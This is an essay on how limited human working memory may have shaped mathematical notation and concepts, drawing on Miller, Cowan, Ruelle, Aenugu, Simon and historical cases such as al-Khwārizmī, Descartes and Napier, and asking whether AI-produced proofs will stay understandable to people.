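# Human memory limits, mathematical notation and the legibility of AI-generated mathematics

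## The argument and the ideas it rests on

Working memory is the small store that holds what a person is thinking about at the moment, such as a phone number they are about to dial or the carried digit in a sum. It has room for only a handful of items, but mathematical arguments can be very long. In *The Nature of Properly Human Mathematics*, the mathematical physicist David Ruelle (2022) cites a 1963 theorem about groups (the algebra of symmetry), whose proof took 255 pages, and the classification of finite simple groups, which takes up 10,000 to 20,000 pages across many papers.

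One explanation of how people cope with limited memory is that they have shaped mathematics to fit it. They invented compact signs and general concepts, each of which packs a lot of material into one of the few places available in memory. AI systems now solve problems that had defeated mathematicians. Sneha Aenugu (2026) says in *Mathematics for and by Human Cognition* that machines have solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions that each carry a prize of a million dollars. If that explanation is right, AI systems may produce mathematics that people cannot take in, because computers don't have to fit their work into a human-sized memory.

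Ruelle makes a version of this argument, and so does Aenugu. It is easier to test in four pieces:

1. People have a very limited working memory.
2. That limit shaped mathematical notation and theory: people invented compact signs and general concepts because they could not hold the longer versions in mind.
3. Compact notation made hard mathematics accessible to people who could not otherwise have done it.
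4. Machines lack the limit, so people may be unable to understand the mathematics that machines produce.

A person could accept some of these claims and reject others. For example, memory may be small, but short notation may have caught on because parchment was expensive and writing was slow. Memory would then not have shaped notation, though notation could still have opened up hard mathematics. The claim about machines could also still hold, since a proof can be too long for its readers to follow, whatever the origin of its notation. But the inference marked by "so" in that claim is weak, because language models learned their mathematics from texts that people wrote, and Aenugu grants that they took over human notation too. Ruelle, who imagines formal results too long and complex for anyone to understand, comes closer to the fourth claim than Aenugu, who worries more that machines without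 human limits will search wastefully and never need a new concept.

### How much fits in mind

Most people can't repeat the letters f b i c b s i b m i r s after reading them once at an even pace. But someone who recognizes FBI, CBS, IBM and IRS as the initials of American agencies and companies has only four things to remember instead of twelve. Psychologists call each of these groups a chunk, meaning several items that a person has learned together so well that they take up one place in working memory. In *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, the psychologist Nelson Cowan (2000) uses these letters to illustrate a stricter definition, in which the items in a chunk have strong associations with one another and much weaker ones with anything else in mind at the time.

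The idea goes back to George Miller's *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956), which described roughly the same number turning up in experiments that otherwise had little in common. In some, listeners heard a single tone and had to say which of a known set it was. They rarely made mistakes with four tones but made many with fourteen. The information they conveyed levelled off at about 2.5 bits, enough to tell six pitches apart. (One bit settles a choice between two equally likely options, and each further bit doubles the number of options.) People could distinguish about five levels of loudness and about four of saltiness, and the average over all the scales for which Miller had data was 6.5. In a different experiment, people saw a scatter of dots for a fifth of a second and reported how many there were. They made no errors with up to five or six dots. Memory span, the longest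 list that a person can repeat straight back, is about seven items for many kinds of material.

Miller admits to having tried to attribute all these sevens to one cause, but he suspected that the number's recurrence was "a pernicious, Pythagorean coincidence". Memory span depends on the number of chunks and hardly at all on how much information each chunk contains, whereas the judgement of tones depends on information. If memory held a fixed quantity of information, a span of seven decimal digits, at 3.3 bits each, would put the limit at about 23 bits. People would then recall only two or three random English words, which carry about 10 bits each, but in an experiment by Hayes they recalled about five. They also recalled only about nine binary digits, although at one bit each the limit would allow about 23.

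People can get round this limit by putting more into each chunk. Miller describes an experiment by Sidney Smith with strings of zeros and ones. None of Smith's subjects could repeat a string as long as 101000100111001110 after hearing it once. But splitting it into threes and replacing each triple with the number it represents in binary gives 5 0 4 7 1 6, which is easy to repeat. Smith practised such schemes until he could repeat about 40 binary digits. Volunteers who had studied a scheme for only five or ten minutes also improved, but by less than the arithmetic predicted, apparently because they were still translating one group when the next arrived. For mathematics, this suggests that a code saves memory only for someone who has practised it until the translation is nearly automatic.

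Cowan argues for a smaller number because seven measures memory aided by rehearsal and chunking. Someone who repeats back a list of eight items may be silently rehearsing five of them while holding only three in the focus of attention, and may also be joining items into chunks that the experimenter does not count. Cowan therefore gathered experiments that prevented or got around these aids. Some briefly showed more items than anyone had time to rehearse. Some had people keep repeating one word while the list was presented, and others looked for the point at which answers suddenly became slower or less accurate. The estimates are three to five chunks for the average adult, with individuals ranging from two to six.

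The usual estimate of working memory capacity is now about four items, and Superbia-Guimarães and Cowan (2026), in *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes*, still put the limit at three or four items or well-learned chunks. But Morra, Patella and Muscella (2024), in *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, list tasks on which adults score above six. They also compared one such task with the standard visual test and found a gap of about one unit. They suggest that people taking the visual test use a unit to keep the procedure itself in mind. *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity* (2024) describes another dispute, over whether memory has separate slots or one shared resource divided among all the items. These disputes barely affect the argument about mathematics, because a page of algebra contains far more than either four or seven items.

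How chunks grow probably matters more. Cowan reasons that a person forming a new chunk on the spot has to hold all of its parts in mind together, so the chunk can start with only about four. Once formed, it takes up one place and can become part of a bigger chunk, with no obvious limit. Cowan cites work on chess by Fernand Gobet and Herbert Simon, in which experts differed from other players in the size of their chunks but not in the number.

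### Seven twos

Mathematics has a written counterpart to chunking. Aenugu's simplest example is seven twos added together:

2 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 2

The sum 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 takes thirteen signs, and a reader has to count the twos to be sure there are seven. The same quantity can be written in three signs as 2 × 7.

Writing 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 as 2 × 7 cuts thirteen signs to three. This is compression, saying the same thing in fewer symbols by using definitions, signs or lemmas (intermediate results proved on the way to a theorem). The sign × belongs to a notation, a system of written signs with rules for combining and rewriting them. One rule allows 7 × 2 in place of 2 × 7, so a person can add two sevens instead of seven twos, which is quicker. Multiplication is also an abstraction, a named concept that stands for many cases or steps and that people can use without going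 through them. For example, people can work out the price of thirty cinema tickets without picturing a column of thirty numbers.

It is easy to compress an expression without abstracting anything. Someone could write Q for the whole string of twos, which is even shorter than 2 × 7, but Q would be no help with eight twos or seven threes. The multiplication sign works for every pair of numbers, including pairs of fractions, where there is no column to add up. Its drawback, which Smith's volunteers also faced, is that people have to learn it first. A child who has not yet done so will find the long line of twos clearer.

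### Ordinary proofs and formal proofs

A proof uses rules of logic to derive a theorem from axioms, the assumptions that a subject starts from. In an ordinary proof, the author writes in prose and formulas for a trained reader and skips steps the reader can supply. This keeps the proof short but also lets mistakes through, and Ruelle remarks that long proofs in natural language often contain them. In a formal proof, the author, human or machine, writes out every step in enough detail for a program to check it.

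Lean is a programming language and proof assistant for writing and checking such proofs. In Lean, the fact about seven twos looks like this:

`theorem seven_twos : 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 2 * 7 := rfl`

The name comes first, then the statement after the colon, then the proof after the sign `:=`. The proof here is `rfl`, short for "reflexivity", which works because both sides compute to the same number. Lean users call a named definition, lemma or theorem a declaration. They also maintain Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems, so that someone proving a new result can cite an old one by name instead of proving it again.

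Most of Lean is there for convenience. It fills in details that the author left implicit and runs programs that search for proofs. Mistakes in those parts do little harm, because a small program called the kernel checks every step of the finished proof against the rules of the logic. The guarantee therefore depends on the kernel, which can itself have bugs. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. (The conjecture is that if you start from any positive whole number, and keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1.) The disproof was invalid, but the kernel accepted it because of a flaw in how it handled one kind of definition. Lean's developers had a fix out an hour after they received a report of the flaw, according to their own account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean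 kernel soundness bug #14576*. An independent checker, nanoda, did not share the bug, but according to the release note from Lean (2026), Kumar also showed how one proof could exploit this flaw and a separate one in nanoda at the same time. Both flaws have since been fixed. Episodes like this are a reason to run important proofs through more than one checker.

Even a perfect kernel can confirm only that the proof establishes the statement as written. A person still has to read the statement and judge whether it is the one mathematicians had in mind.

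### Checkable, followable, understood

A proof is checkable if a machine can verify it, followable if a person can go through it and agree to each step, and understood when a person grasps why the theorem is true. Even simple arithmetic shows the difference between following and understanding. To confirm that 2 × 7 = 7 × 2, a child can add up seven twos, then two sevens, and get 14 both times. Each step is easy to follow, but the agreement still looks like a coincidence. If the child instead lays out counters in two rows of seven and walks round to the side of the table, the same counters make seven rows of two, and the child can see that the swap would work for any pair of numbers. Ruelle makes the same distinction for long computer proofs, which a person may verify step by step without any global understanding.

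These levels do not always build on one another. Mathematicians can grasp from an outline why a theorem holds without checking the details, some of which may turn out to be wrong. A proof that a specialist follows easily may also be opaque to everyone else.

A result in logic shows how far apart checking and understanding can be. Boolean algebra is the algebra of true and false statements. Textbooks build it from several axioms, but a single equation is enough:

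((p · q) · r) · (p · ((p · r) · p)) = r

The dot means "not both", so p · q is false when p and q are both true, and true otherwise. A reader can confirm that the equation holds by trying all eight combinations of true and false. It is harder to show that every other law of Boolean algebra follows from it. Stephen Wolfram, the founder of the software company Wolfram Research, says he discovered this by automated theorem proving in January 2000. He shares the credit with William McCune, Robert Veroff and colleagues. They published a proof in 2002, working from a list of 25 candidates that Wolfram had sent, as Bruno Le Floch points out in the online discussion that Burris (2025) opened in *A single axiom for Boolean algebra*.

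Wolfram's version of the proof has 307 steps, and a computer can easily check it. It is less clear whether people can follow it. In his January 2025 essay *Who Can Understand the Proof?*, Wolfram wrote that nobody had made much headway in understanding it after a quarter of a century. In *Logic, Explainability and the Future of Understanding* (2018), he called it straightforward to verify each step, but in 2025 he described the very first step as "pretty difficult to follow". The two remarks are more or less compatible, because many of the steps combine two earlier equations by making substitutions in both at once, and it is easier to confirm that such a step obeys the rules than to see what it does.

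The case also shows that shortening a proof may not make it easier to understand. Wolfram looked most closely at the part that proves p · q = q · p, which takes 104 steps. Using only the original axiom, it would take 83,314, so the lemmas already shorten it by a factor of about 800, yet it remains baffling. Wolfram considered naming the most common expressions but judged that this would make the proof neither much shorter nor easier to understand. He also found 49 lemmas that appear in every one of a large family of related proofs. Taking them as extra axioms cut the proof to 51 lemmas, but it seemed no clearer. Human proofs usually rely on theorems that the reader already knows, whereas hardly any of the most important lemmas here seem to match anything in the mathematical literature. Wolfram thinks it would help to find an abstraction that is also useful in many other proofs, as the multiplication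 sign is for sums, but he cannot say whether one exists.

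## How a small memory could produce notation and concepts

Ruelle and Aenugu link memory to notation in different ways. Ruelle compares what is logically possible with what a brain can handle. Aenugu assumes that thinking takes time and effort, and works out when a new concept saves enough of both to justify finding it.

### Properly human mathematics

From the usual axioms of set theory, mathematicians could derive an endless series of theorems such as 1 + 1 = 2, 1 + 2 = 3, and so on. Instead, they write about a small selection of theorems, which they organise around structures such as groups, geometric objects and compact spaces. These structures are generally not visible in the axioms, and Ruelle wants to explain where they come from.

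"Properly human mathematics" is Ruelle's name for ordinary proofs that make no essential use of a computer. The argument about it goes roughly like this:

1. The brain is slow, makes mistakes and has very little working memory.
2. People therefore favour short formulations, meaning words and short strings of symbols.
3. To keep formulations short, people give names to concepts and structures, and then think in terms of those.
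4. Some theorems have short statements but very long proofs. People cope by cutting a long proof into definitions and lemmas and by building on results they already have.
5. The theorems that people can understand are the ones they can reach in this way, and these are only a small part of what follows from the axioms.

Ruelle cites the mathematician John von Neumann's estimate that a neuron takes between a ten-thousandth and a hundredth of a second to react. A computer's basic operations take a millionth to a billionth of a second, or less. *Post-human mathematics* (Ruelle, 2013), an earlier version of the argument, estimates that people write mathematics in units of a few lines, whereas a computer could handle 100,000 pages. Ruelle puts working memory at about seven objects. If Cowan's lower estimate is right, people need short formulations even more.

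Some short theorems have very long proofs, and this has nothing to do with brains. If a formula could take the length of any provable statement and give a limit on the length of its shortest proof, a computer could find out whether a statement was provable by trying every proof up to that limit. It could then find out whether any given computer program would ever stop running. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no program can do this in every case, so any limit that a computer could calculate from a statement's length will be too low for some theorems.

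A machine that had spent 10,000 pages proving a theorem would, like a person, do better to cite the theorem next time than to prove it again. So at least some of the organisation that Ruelle describes would be useful to any reasoner, and Ruelle accepts this. *Post-human mathematics* gives a logical reason for the structure of mathematics as well as the human ones, and leaves open which matters more. The 2022 paper likewise claims only that the brain's limits, together with logical necessity, explain the use of structures "at least in part".

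Machines should arrive at concepts that people recognise if mathematical concepts are shaped mainly by logic, but they may not if those concepts are shaped mainly by human brains. Ruelle imagined two ways in which machine mathematics could then become impenetrable. A computer might prove an interesting theorem by a long formal argument with no reasonably brief translation into human language. Or the theorem itself might have no brief translation, and people would know it was important only because it implied conjectures they understood.

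The last step of Ruelle's argument is weaker than it looks. Any finite list of theorems covers a tiny part of the infinitely many possible ones, however good the writer's memory is. A small memory could only affect which theorems people choose. Ruelle also attributes short formulations to language, slowness and limited memory together, so we can't tell from his argument how much of the effect comes from memory.

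Features of the brain other than its small memory may also shape mathematics. Wolfram, in *Mathematics and the brain*, suggests that some constructs are common in mathematics because they are easier for the brain to manipulate. While designing Mathematica, his company's mathematics software, he found that people fairly easily understood trees, in which each item branches into others below it. He never found a way to make general networks, in which any item can connect to any other, as easy to understand. This is only one designer's experience, but a network with few items can still have a confusing shape, so the number of items may not be the whole difficulty. Wolfram also remarks that some mathematicians think in symbols and others in pictures or abstract patterns, which makes it harder to explain the mathematics they share by how "the brain" works.

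### Searching in groups

Aenugu starts from resource rationality, the view that thinking makes the best use of limited time, memory and energy. On this view, a small working memory has a benefit as well as drawbacks, because it pushes people towards ways of thinking that need fewer of these resources.

Suppose someone needs one fact out of 4,096. In a plain list, they may have to look at all of them. Now suppose they have sorted the facts into groups of four, the groups into larger groups of four, and so on, until there are only four headings at the top. They pick one of the four headings, then one of the four items under it, and reach the fact after six choices, having looked at 24 items.

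In general, looking through N facts in a plain list costs N. With groups of C, it costs about C × log_C N, where log_C N is the number of levels. For 4,096 facts, the numbers are:

| Size of each group | Levels | Things to look at | Groups to name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 24 | 1,364 |
| 8 | 4 | 32 | 584 |
| 64 | 2 | 128 | 64 |
| No groups | 1 | 4,096 | 0 |

Aenugu concludes that someone who can compare only a few things at a time has to group them, and that grouping makes the search much less work. Each named group works like an abstraction.

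The formula leaves out the effort of making the groups and learning their names, and small groups need many names. If learning each name took as much effort as looking at ten facts, groups of 64 would take less effort overall than groups of four until the person had done 125 searches. Groups of four are better for someone who will use them for years. Smith's codes for binary digits likewise took practice to give their full benefit.

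### When a new concept is worth finding

Grouping helps people find their way among concepts they already have. Aenugu has a second model for when they should look for new ones.

Cutting two opposite corners off a chessboard leaves 62 squares. Can 31 dominoes cover them, if each domino covers two neighbouring squares? Most people start laying dominoes, get close, fail, and try again. Checking every arrangement would settle the question, but there are far too many. This is a cognitive bottleneck, a point where a problem is solvable in principle but requires more than a person can remember or work through.

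Considering the colours of the squares solves the problem. Opposite corners of a chessboard have the same colour, so removing them leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Every domino covers one square of each colour, so 31 dominoes would cover 31 of each. The dominoes therefore can't cover the board, and someone who sees this doesn't need to keep trying arrangements.

Aenugu's model describes when to make such a switch. Each step of work has a cost, c, and brings the person some distance closer to the goal, ΔV. The return on the step is the second divided by the first:

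return = ΔV / c

A bottleneck shows up as a return that falls and stays low. Aenugu describes three ways in which people notice one:

- **Tedium** comes from long stretches of repetitive work that bring little progress. Adding up the whole numbers from 1 to 100 one at a time is an example.
- **Frustration** comes from repeated attempts that fail, as with the dominoes. Aenugu measures it as the gap between the progress a person expected and the progress they made.
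- **Planning failure** happens when a person has looked as many steps ahead as they can and found no solution.

Each gives the person some evidence about the cost of carrying on with the concepts they have. They should look for a new concept if

cost of finding the concept + cost of solving the problem with it < cost of solving the problem without it

All of these are expected amounts of work, because nobody knows in advance how long a search will take. They can include the number of operations, the effort of searching, the demand on memory and the number of steps a person has to plan ahead.

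Aenugu has a separate condition for concepts that people use again. A concept has this wider value if, averaged over the problems that people are likely to meet, it makes solving them cheaper:

average of (cost without the concept − cost with it) > 0

In Aenugu's account, people also remember such concepts better because they forget what they rarely use. People get more practice with a concept that works in many subjects than with one that works in a single proof.

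Neither condition's formula includes the number of problems the abstraction will be used on. Suppose that an abstraction takes 500 units of effort to find and saves 40 units on each problem. Someone with one problem to solve should not look for it, because they would use 500 units to save 40. Yet the condition on reuse is met, since it requires only that the saving of 40 be more than zero. The total saving exceeds the effort of finding the abstraction only from the 13th problem, when it reaches 520. Aenugu makes this point only in words, writing that future savings can make up for the effort of discovery.

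The number of problems matters because some concepts are worth having only when there are many problems to use them on. In long arithmetic, each sum can be done without a new method, and a better one is worth having only because there are so many sums. With the dominoes, carrying on without a new idea takes so much work that the idea is worth having for that one problem.

Finding the abstraction takes 500 units of effort, but a student who can learn it with 60 saves more than that by the second problem. A concept could therefore save mathematicians effort as a group even if finding it takes the discoverer more effort than it saves them.

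A small memory may push people towards general concepts, but one of the limits on Aenugu's list works against them. People tend to value a reward less the longer they have to wait for it. If each saving of 40 counts for 10% less than the one before, all the future savings together are worth at most 400. That is less than 500, so a person who thought this way would never look for the abstraction.

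### Would a large memory remove the pressure?

The formula for searching in groups, C × log_C N, complicates attempts to explain groups by memory. It equals ln N × (C / ln C), and C / ln C is smallest when C is about 2.7, whatever N is. Group sizes must be whole numbers, and searching 4,096 facts takes 24 steps with groups of two, three or four.

This calculation doesn't depend on how much the searcher can hold in mind. A computer with room for all 4,096 facts would still look at about 170 times fewer things if it used groups of four, saving time and electricity just as a person would save effort. A small memory forces people to use groups, but groups would be useful even without that limit.

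By the formula, groups of eight take only a third more work than groups of four, so a memory twice as large would not have put people at much of a disadvantage. The closeness of 2.7 to Cowan's estimate of working memory is therefore weak evidence of a connection between them.

The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon made the general case for hierarchy long before this, in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), with a story about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches each have 1,000 parts. Whenever the phone rings, they have to put down their work, and anything unfinished falls apart. Tempus builds each watch in one go. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten units into a bigger one, and joins ten of those into a watch. If there is a one in a hundred chance of an interruption with each part, Tempus almost never finishes a watch, and Simon estimates that he takes about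 4,000 times as long per watch as Hora. The true figure is nearer 2,000, because Simon counts only five parts per attempt for Hora when most attempts run to the full ten.

Hora does better because his finished units stay together; memory limits neither watchmaker. Simon applies the same idea to proving theorems, where a partial result that is recognisable progress serves as a stable unit. For example, a mathematician who has proved a lemma can stop work without losing it. Simon also calculated that if the stable units at every level have about s parts each, the time needed to assemble a system of n parts grows in proportion to log_s n. This is the same logarithm as Aenugu's, although Simon meant his theory to cover biological evolution as well as thought.

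*Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity* (Soni and Frank, 2025) offers similar evidence from a simulation of working memory. It used networks modelled on two parts of the brain, the prefrontal cortex and the basal ganglia. The networks saw up to four coloured bars one after another and then had to recall the colour of one. They had to learn from rewards which memory slot to put each colour in and which to read from later. Some could also merge similar colours into one chunk.

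Four slots were enough to store four bars without chunking, but the networks that could chunk still did better. Even with eight slots, networks that couldn't chunk recalled colours no more precisely than networks with two slots that could, although the eight-slot networks guessed slightly less often. To recall one colour, they read from about 2.5 slots on average and mixed up the contents. Soni and Frank attribute this to the difficulty of learning. The reward depends on whether the network got the colour right, but doesn't identify which of its many decisions was responsible. Using the same slot for several colours gives the network more practice with each decision.

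These networks recalled colours rather than doing mathematics. Their chunks also blurred the colours together, whereas a good definition loses nothing that matters. But the networks show that a learner can benefit from chunks even when it has plenty of room to store things separately.

Memory may still have mattered in the history of notation, but the effort of thinking could have been enough on its own to produce notation. Aenugu's condition for seeking a new concept also does not require a small memory, because memory demand is only one of the burdens it can include. Anything that has to spend resources on computation, including a machine, should sometimes benefit from looking for new concepts.

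How often a machine has reason to invent concepts depends on how much work it needs to solve problems and to find abstractions. Suppose that solving problems takes one-twentieth of the work it did before, but finding abstractions takes just as much. An abstraction that took 500 units of work to find and saved 40 per problem now saves only 2, so it gives a net saving from the 251st problem instead of the 13th. If finding abstractions also takes one-twentieth of the work, the net saving starts at the 13th problem again. So a machine has less reason than a person to invent concepts only if its advantage over people is greater in searching for solutions than in finding abstractions. Whether it is must be tested by experiment, because it doesn't follow from the machine's having a large memory.

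Psychologists had argued before Aenugu that a small memory can be useful. *More Is Not Always Better* (Hertwig and Todd, 2003) describes work by Kareev and colleagues on how people detect correlations. A small sample tends to make a real correlation look stronger than it is, so someone who can consider only a few cases at once may spot it sooner. In one study, people with smaller working memories detected correlations faster and made better predictions from them. Relying on small samples also increases the risk of seeing a correlation that isn't there. Here too, though, the advantage comes from looking at small samples, which a person with a large memory could choose to do.

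Hertwig and Todd also suggest that small memories may be a by-product of the evolution of simple strategies, although the usual view is that small memories led people to develop those strategies. This makes little difference to the origin of notation, because whatever made human memory small probably did so long before anyone wrote an equation.

### Groups that have to be opened

The search can take 24 steps only if the searcher can reject a group without looking inside it. Alphabetical order makes this easy for someone checking the spelling of "acrophobia", but it doesn't help someone looking for the word for a fear of heights, because that word could be under any letter.

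A mathematician looking for a useful lemma is often somewhere between these two cases, with some areas looking hopeless and several looking possible. Suppose the 4,096 facts are in nested groups of four, and two of the four headings look promising at each level. A searcher who follows up both has to look at 252 items, instead of the 24 needed when only one heading looks promising. With three promising headings the number rises to 1,456, and with four it is 5,460. That is more than the 4,096 items there would be without groups, because the searcher reads every heading as well as every fact.

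Simon illustrates how much depends on such clues with a safe that has ten dials, each with a hundred settings. Someone trying combinations blindly would need about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at the right setting, the average falls to about 500. The safe has ten separate dials in both cases, so dividing the problem into ten parts helps only if there is a way to tell that one part is right before the others are.

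Researchers who wrote planning programs faced the same difficulty. Their programs first make a rough plan that ignores the details and then fill them in. Knoblock (1990), in *A theory of abstraction for hierarchical planning*, showed that this can reduce the search from exponential to linear in the size of the problem. His example was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. But the proof relies on assumptions that Knoblock calls difficult to guarantee in general.

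Rough plans are effective if the program can fill in the details of any rough plan without having to go back and change it. Bacchus and Yang, in *Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving*, call this a strong requirement that is not often met in practice. In *The Expected Value of Hierarchical Problem-Solving* (1992), they worked out what to expect without it. Rough plans save a lot of work if nearly all of them succeed. They also save work if nearly all fail, presumably because the program soon detects the failure. If the success rate is in between, they may bring no benefit.

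Bad groups can make a search worse than using no groups. In *Hierarchical A∗*, Holte, Perez and colleagues tested a program on eight kinds of problem, with 200 examples of each. The program lumped neighbouring positions together, solved this simpler version, and used the answer to guide its search through the full problem. The first version examined more positions than a blind search on all eight kinds. The worst case was again the Tower of Hanoi, where it examined over 17 times as many because it kept going over the same groups. The program beat blind search on all eight once the researchers made it remember earlier results and use larger groups.

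So the same puzzle became much easier with one way of grouping and much harder with another. A small memory may force people to group things, but it doesn't determine which groups they make. Mathematicians have had to find groupings in which they can usually tell whether a group is worth opening without opening it. The model of searching in groups assumes they already have such groupings.

### Where the concept comes from

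A person could use Aenugu's condition to decide to stop laying dominoes, but it would not help them think of the colours. Aenugu describes the theory as "deliberately agnostic" about how people come up with abstractions and leaves that question for future research.

The omission affects the part the theory does cover. To decide whether to look for a new concept, a person has to estimate how hard it will be to find and how much it will help, before knowing what it is. Someone who is stuck knows that the old method is laborious, but can't tell from this whether there is a better one. Wolfram's 307-step proof may be a case where no better method exists.

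Aenugu also grants that nobody has yet established that boredom causes people to restructure a problem, although some historical accounts seem to fit the idea. People may instead give up on a long calculation because they have something better to do. These motives are hard to separate in historical sources. John Napier, who invented logarithms, for example, complained in the same passage about the tedium, delays and mistakes involved in long calculations.

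## Historical cases: algebra, logarithms and the calculus

Like Napier, the French philosopher and mathematician René Descartes explained in writing why his invention was useful. He gave memory as a reason for using short symbols. Such statements are good evidence of an inventor's motives, but other people may have adopted the invention for different reasons.

### Descartes and the briefest symbols

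In Rule Sixteen of the unfinished *Rules for the Direction of the Mind* (about 1628), Descartes tells readers to use very concise symbols to write down anything that the conclusion depends on but that needs no immediate attention. He reasons that "memory is often unreliable", and that people waste attention if they have to keep refreshing it while they think about something else. Short symbols let them run through everything quickly and grasp as much as possible at once. Descartes also advises against considering more than two dimensions of a problem at a time. His reasoning is close to the modern argument from working memory, which no one measured until three centuries later.

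*Descartes on the Role of Diagrams and Symbols in Mathematics* (Scaramal, 2025) gives Descartes' own example of replacing words with symbols. He writes 2a³ instead of a phrase about twice the magnitude that the letter a stands for, with three "relations" in it (his way of describing a cube). Descartes was also the first to write powers with small raised numbers and to use x, y and z for unknowns. In the *Discourse on the Method* (1637), he explains that he pictured quantities as straight lines when he wanted to think about one relation by itself, because he could imagine nothing simpler, and used the briefest possible symbols when he wanted to remember several relations or take them in together. He thought the algebra of his time had so many rules and symbols that it confused the mind.

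The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes thought symbols made mathematics harder to read, and complained that very few people could read them. Readers had to turn the symbols into words and then the words into ideas, which Hobbes called "a double labour of the mind". Scaramal points out that only readers who are not yet fluent in the symbols have this difficulty. Smith's volunteers had the same trouble with their codes for binary digits. Hobbes accepted that mathematicians needed symbols to find proofs, but wanted them to remove the symbols before publishing, like scaffolding.

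### Algebra in words and in signs

Al-Khwārizmī wrote the oldest surviving book on algebra, in Arabic, in the early ninth century. *The several faces and the interlaced roots of the "New Algebra"* (Høyrup, 2026) compares it with a 1748 book by Leonhard Euler. Al-Khwārizmī writes in ordinary sentences, with one unknown and specific numbers. Euler calculates with symbols, introduces as many unknowns as he needs, and uses letters to stand for any number.

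One of al-Khwārizmī's problems is "one square, and ten roots of the same, amount to thirty-nine dirhems". (A dirhem is a coin, used here as a unit.) In the translation that Høyrup quotes, the solution is to halve the number of roots, which gives five, and multiply this by itself to get twenty-five. Adding this to thirty-nine gives sixty-four, whose root is eight. Taking away half the number of roots leaves three.

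In modern signs, the problem and its solution are:

x² + 10x = 39

x = √(5² + 39) − 5 = 3

The symbolic version is shorter and stays on the page while the reader works. It is also easy to generalise. Replacing the numbers with letters gives √((b/2)² + c) − b/2 as the solution of x² + bx = c, whereas a reader of the verbal recipe has to work out which numbers would change. Al-Khwārizmī needed six types of equation. The Mathematical Association of America prints examples beside their modern forms, such as "squares are equal to roots" beside ax² = bx. A modern student can treat all six as cases of ax² + bx + c = 0, but this depends on accepting zero and negative values of a, b and c as well as on the shorter notation.

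Algebra benefited from treating a whole expression as one object, much as a person treats FBI as one chunk, and some medieval authors could do this before they had a short way to write it. Høyrup (2015), in *Embedding*, describes a fourteenth-century Tuscan manuscript that shows how to add 24 divided by 4 to 24 divided by 6, using the usual rule for fractions. It then adds 100 divided by "a thing" to 100 divided by "a thing and five" in the same modern way, entirely in words, treating "a thing and five" as a single number. Dardi of Pisa had a short sign for the unknown, c, in 1344, but he wrote thirty unknowns as 30 over c. This looked like a fraction but did not mean a division, so nobody could calculate with it.

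Høyrup attributes the development of algebra mostly to competition. Italian masters who taught merchants' and artisans' sons to calculate did not teach them algebra, but used it to impress the towns and parents who might hire them. Some of their solutions were wrong, but the towns and parents could not tell. In sixteenth-century France, mathematicians challenged one another with hard problems, many from Greek geometry. Descartes and the earlier French algebraist François Viète each applied algebra to geometry and gave a letter to every line in a diagram, whether they knew its length or not. Letters for known quantities, which later historians saw as the great innovation, came to them as "a gift not asked for".

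This fits only partly with Descartes' explanation. The Dutch scholar Isaac Beeckman recorded in October 1628 that Descartes had invented a general algebra, but Descartes was still using the notation of his old school textbook then and had changed it by 1632. His ideas about memory may well have guided that change, though they would explain the raised numbers better than the letters.

Memory also can't explain the timing. People presumably had as little working memory in 1344 as in 1637, and Indian mathematicians had already come up with algebraic signs, as had mathematicians in north-west Africa and Muslim Spain in the late twelfth century. Høyrup argues that people do not deliberately make tools for problems that arise only once the tools exist. The Italian masters could solve their problems without general-purpose brackets. Those came into use with the calculus, where mathematicians had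 to put long expressions inside other expressions.

Printing may have mattered too. According to Heeffer, in *The role of typographical fixity in the acceptance of algebraic symbolism*, aids to memorising became less important once people could look up solved problems in a book. So while algebraic symbols were spreading, people had less need to remember methods over months and years. But a printed book does much less for someone who is losing track halfway through a calculation.

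### Logarithms

In 1614, Napier's *Mirifici Logarithmorum Canonis Descriptio* introduced logarithms, which let people replace the numbers in a multiplication with other numbers and add those instead. In the version that later became standard, the logarithm of a number is the exponent that 10 needs to produce it, so the logarithm of 100 is 2 and the logarithm of 1,000 is 3. Adding 2 and 3 gives 5, which is the logarithm of 100,000, the product of 100 and 1,000.

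To multiply 2,345 by 6,789 by hand, a person has to do sixteen small multiplications, carry digits, and add up four rows. With a table of logarithms, the calculation is:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Look up the logarithm of 2,345 | 3.37014 |
| Look up the logarithm of 6,789 | 3.83181 |
| Add them | 7.20195 |
| Find the number with this logarithm | about 15,920,000 |

The exact answer is 15,920,205. Anyone who needs those last digits has to use a table with more decimal places.

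Napier's own logarithms worked differently from modern ones. He imagined one point moving along a line at a steady speed. A second point started at the same speed, 10,000,000 units from the end of its line, and slowed down so that its speed stayed proportional to the distance it had left. The logarithm of that remaining distance was the distance the steady point had covered. The logarithm of 10,000,000 was therefore zero, and smaller numbers had larger logarithms. The main rule was that if a is to b as c is to d, the logarithm of d is the logarithm of b plus the logarithm of c, minus the logarithm of a. Henry Briggs published a table of the modern kind ten years later.

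Napier explained logarithms in words, with diagrams of moving points, and they saved work because someone had calculated a long table in advance. Neither the explanation nor the saving depended on a compact sign. In his preface, Napier complains about long calculations but doesn't mention any difficulty in keeping things in mind. Logarithms therefore support the view that effort leads people to look for new concepts, but they provide little evidence about memory.

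Logarithms also show how much the value of a technique depends on reuse. According to the Open University's *Spreading the word about logarithms*, editions of Napier's tables or similar ones had appeared in France, Germany and the Netherlands within a decade. The English translation was dedicated to the East India Company, which had ships to navigate. *Mathematical work of John Napier* reports that the German astronomer Johannes Kepler admitted that checking Tycho Brahe's astronomical records would have been impossible without the new technique. The table was very laborious to make, but a navigator or astronomer could use it for a whole career. Calculators have since made the tables unnecessary, but mathematicians still use logarithms for reasons unrelated to long multiplication.

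### Two notations for the calculus

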